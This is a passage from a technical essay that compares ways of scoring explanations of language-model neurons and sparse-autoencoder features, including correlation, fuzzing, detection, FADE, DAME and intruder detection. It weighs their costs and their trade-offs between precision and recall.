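- **Clarity:** A language model writes texts that fit the explanation. Clarity is high if the unit is more active on these than on ordinary texts.
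- **Responsiveness:** A language model rates how strongly natural texts express the concept. Responsiveness is high if the unit is more active on texts that clearly express it than on texts that don't.
- **Purity:** As in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, this measures whether the unit's strongest activations fall only on texts with the concept. It uses the same ratings as responsiveness.
- **Faithfulness:** This is a causal test of whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

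Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2*A* − 1|, where *A* is the chance that a random text with the concept has a higher activation than a random text without it. Purity is the average precision when the activation is used to detect the concept.

One SAE feature in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". The explanation scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, presumably because a model that writes about belts mostly writes about clothing. Another explanation had low purity because it captured only the main meaning of its feature.

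Puri and colleagues also tested Transluce's explanations on 1,000 random neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many explanations with high simulation scores had low purity. The top tenth by simulation score did only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites this work for the claim that simulation misses many kinds of failure. Because the comparison relies on Transluce's own simulation scores, it can't show how much of the problem comes from the correlation formula and how much from the choice of test inputs.

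FADE's scores don't separate the two errors perfectly either. Purity was low both for the explanation that left out meanings and for one that was too broad. With four scores, there is also often no method that is best on all of them. For one SAE, a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.72 for responsiveness and 0.53 for purity, while the explanations on Neuronpedia scored 0.67 and 0.60. Anyone choosing between them must decide how much each score matters.

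Correlation is too rigid if it is the only score. Adding precision and recall takes little extra work, because they can be computed from the same two lists as the correlation. A researcher only has to choose a cut-off and report it.

### Explanations that name a yes-or-no concept

An explanation such as "legal terms" specifies which words should activate a unit, but not how strongly. Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should work as a classifier that separates the passages that activate a feature from those that don't. They reason that SAE features are inactive on almost all inputs, so predicting zero on those inputs and the average non-zero activation on the rest could capture most of the variance.

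This argument is less damaging to correlation than it seems. If yes-or-no predictions capture more than half of the variance, a perfect yes-or-no explanation has a correlation above √0.5, or about 0.71. If they capture less, a score that ignores activation strength misses a large part of what the unit does.

There is also direct evidence that activation strength carries information. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) showed a language model five passages that all activated the same feature and asked it to find the odd one out. Four passages came from one tenth of the feature's activation range and the fifth from a different tenth. If a feature stood for a single yes-or-no concept, weak and strong examples should look alike, and the model should succeed about 20% of the time. With four of the strongest examples and one of the weakest, it succeeded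 51% of the time. With four weak examples and a strong one, it did no better than chance, and sometimes worse.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features vary by degree, have more than one meaning, or both. Their test doesn't show which, since a feature's weak activations might belong to a second meaning.

Zhang and Wang's score, DAME, tests whether an explanation predicts how strongly a feature activates. A language model reads the explanation and three inputs, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and ranks the inputs by expected activation. The score is the share of rankings that are perfect, which would be one in six with random guessing. They tested it on 80 artificial features, each with a correct explanation and one that swapped the middle and high activations. DAME rated the correct explanation higher for all 80. Predicting activations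 in discrete levels, as simulation does, did so for 67, and yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22. The test was bound to be hard for yes-or-no scores because the swap didn't change where a feature was active, but it does identify a mistake they are likely to miss.

Even whether a text contains a concept is often a matter of degree. FADE's raters can rate a concept as absent, partly expressed or clearly expressed, and the method discards the "partly" ratings. In a check with GPT-4o as the rater, 24,766 ratings were "partly" and 19,716 were "clearly". The "partly" ratings were also the least reliable, with GPT-4o mini giving the same rating in fewer than half of those cases. Discarding them makes the data cleaner, but it removes more than half of the cases rated as at least partly expressing the concept.

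The objection is partly right, because even a perfect yes-or-no explanation scores below 1 if the unit's non-zero activations vary in strength. Two equally accurate labels can therefore get quite different scores. The highest score a yes-or-no explanation can reach depends only on the true activations, so researchers can report it beside the correlation.

### The price of token-by-token simulation

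Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 70B as the judge. They also measured how well the cheaper scores agreed with simulation on 800 explanations, and how well each score agreed with human ratings of 81 explanations.

| Score | Cost for 100,000 features | Pearson correlation with simulation | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
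|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulation | $3,600 or $18,700 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The lower price for simulation is for predicting all tokens at once, which requires token probabilities that the providers of the best closed models did not offer. The higher price is for predicting one token at a time. Embedding scoring is cheap because it uses a small model to turn the explanation and the passages into vectors, then measures how similar they are. Prices will have changed since, but the number of tokens each method needs should be more stable. Token-by-token simulation uses about 25 times as many as fuzzing.

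With only 81 explanations, a 95% confidence interval around simulation's correlation of 0.60 would run from roughly 0.44 to 0.72. The table is therefore weak evidence that fuzzing agrees with people better than simulation does. It does suggest that simulation has no clear advantage to justify its price.

Fuzzing and simulation scores agree well on average but can differ widely for a single feature. Paulo and colleagues describe an explanation about web addresses with query parameters that scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the judge to recognize whether the marked text was part of a web address, while simulation required it to predict which parts of the address activated the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score where possible, because the scores fail in different ways.

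For a project with millions of features, cost is a good reason to override the default, but not to drop correlation altogether. At these prices, simulating a random 1,000 of the 100,000 features would add $36 or $187 to the bill, depending on the method. The sample should be random because sampling only the features with the best fuzzing scores would miss good explanations that fuzzing had rated badly.

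The objection is weak for image models, where simulation over a whole dataset is already practical. *DUNE* (2026) measures correlation on held-out images, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports it alongside AUC and the average activation on generated images.

### When one error costs more than the other

Some users care mostly about one kind of mistake. Suppose an operator wants an alarm for requests for medical advice, which make up 1,000 of a million messages. Two units have the explanation "requests for medical advice", and the alarm would go off whenever the chosen unit is active. If all of a unit's activations are equally strong, the numbers might look like this:

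| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision of the explanation | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Recall of the explanation | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Correlation | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Medical requests detected | 900 | 400 |
| Medical requests missed | 100 | 600 |
| False alarms | 1,350 | 44 |

Units A and B have the same correlation but make very different errors. Unit A detects nine out of ten requests but raises 1,350 false alarms. Unit B raises hardly any false alarms but misses most of the requests. Unit A is the better choice only if a missed request is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

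An operator who wants few false alarms needs a unit with high recall, but might mistakenly choose unit A for its high precision. False alarms occur when the unit is active and the explanation *doesn't* apply, whereas precision measures how often the unit is active when the explanation does apply.

Replacing correlation with F1 or IoU wouldn't help, because both treat precision and recall alike. The two units have the same F1 (0.55) and IoU (0.38). The operator needs the two error rates, measured at the activation level that will trigger the alarm.

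Error rates can be hard to estimate for rare concepts. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found in simulations that precision, recall and IoU converged similarly for an ordinary concept, but that recall and AUC did much worse than precision and IoU for a rare one. It is therefore important to report the uncertainty of each error rate, especially if the alarm is for something rare.

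Now suppose the same two units appear in a survey of what a layer's features respond to. If the aim is to compare the average quality of explanations from two methods, neither error does obvious harm, and it is reasonable to score both explanations 0.60. For someone who reads the survey as a catalogue, unit A's explanation is arguably worse. It accounts for only 40% of the unit's activity, so the catalogue may be missing a whole second meaning. Unit B's explanation is too general, but it covers nearly everything the unit responds to.

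The preference changes if readers want to tell similar features apart. A layer may have a dozen features that respond to "stop" in different contexts, and the explanation "the word 'stop'" would have high recall for all of them. EleutherAI proposed testing explanations on passages that activate a feature's closest neighbours, which would expose this vagueness.

### Interpretability without an explanation

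Paulo and Belrose raise the more basic objection that an explanation's score depends partly on how researchers produced the explanation, including the prompt and the number of examples the explainer saw. They also question whether an interpretable feature needs a short verbal description. In their view, a feature is interpretable if a person who has seen some inputs that activate it can recognise others.

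Their main test, intruder detection, doesn't use an explanation of the feature. A judge sees four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. For 105 SAE features in a small language model, people succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The success rate was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for only one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the human scores.

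The human tests call for some caution, partly because the two researchers did them themselves. Also, the active tokens were marked in the four matching passages, while random tokens were marked in the intruder. Random marks can look odd whatever the feature is, so some answers may have been easier than intended.

Even a perfect version of the test could not replace correlation, because it would give an accurate explanation and an absurd explanation of the same feature the same score. But it is useful for interpreting a low correlation. If people can easily find the intruder, the feature has a recognisable pattern, and the fault probably lies with the explanation or the simulator. If they can't, the feature itself may be hard to interpret.

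### Does a shared metric make results comparable?

The best argument for a default score is that it lets readers compare papers. Critics of simulation also see a need for this. Puri and colleagues complain that comparison is difficult because each method comes with its own criteria, and Paulo and Belrose describe a weak consensus about which benchmarks to use. Correlation has an advantage as a common score because many studies already use it. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* lists 11 studies that use a simulator's correlation, more than for any other measure.

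The survey also says that frameworks with several kinds of score, such as FADE, are becoming the new standard. The survey's two authors work at institutions that were also involved in FADE, so this judgement is not entirely independent. But other papers have adopted FADE's scores, including *Semantic Regexes*, which reports them alongside detection.

A default also makes it harder to pick a flattering score. In the FADE comparison above, the developer of the word-frequency method could claim to beat Neuronpedia by reporting only responsiveness, and Neuronpedia could claim the opposite by reporting only purity. A researcher could also find a flattering score by chance. If two methods are equally good and a researcher compares them on five unrelated scores, the chance that at least one difference is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real scores partly measure the same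 things, so the true figure would be lower. With an agreed default, researchers can still report other scores, but readers will notice if the usual one is missing.

But using the same formula isn't enough to make scores comparable. *NeuronScope* computes correlation on held-out text and *DUNE* on held-out images, while *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* prompts for one prediction per text instead of one per token. All three report a Pearson correlation, but their scores shouldn't be compared. Even a single explanation can get very different scores on different test sets, as the "stop" unit showed.

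Agreeing on correlation settles only one of the four choices in the NeuronEval framework of Oikarinen and colleagues. Leaving the other three open matters less within a single paper, where every method can be tested on the same units and inputs with the same simulator. To compare results across papers, researchers would also have to agree on those three, including how to sample the dataset.

Researchers could also publish the true and predicted activations for every test input, along with each input's probability of being selected. Readers who prefer another metric, such as precision, recall or AUPRC, could then calculate it without repeating the experiment. They could also see how the inputs were chosen, although this wouldn't correct a bad choice.

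### Scores for different purposes

| Purpose | Main score | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare explanations of the same units | Correlation on a large uniform or reweighted sample | Precision, recall and the score of a shuffled explanation |
| Screen millions of features | Detection and fuzzing | Correlation for a random sample of features |
| Use a unit as an alarm | False alarms and misses at the chosen activation level | Correlation, to show how well the explanation fits at other levels |
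| Check whether an explanation conveys strength | Correlation or a ranking test such as DAME | The highest correlation that a yes-or-no explanation could reach |
| Find out whether a unit is interpretable at all | Intruder detection | The best correlation that any explanation has achieved |
| Predict what changing a unit will do | A causal test on the model's output | Correlation, as a measure of the input side only |
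| Train an explainer | Correlation, with limits on length and wording | A score that played no part in the training, and human judgements |
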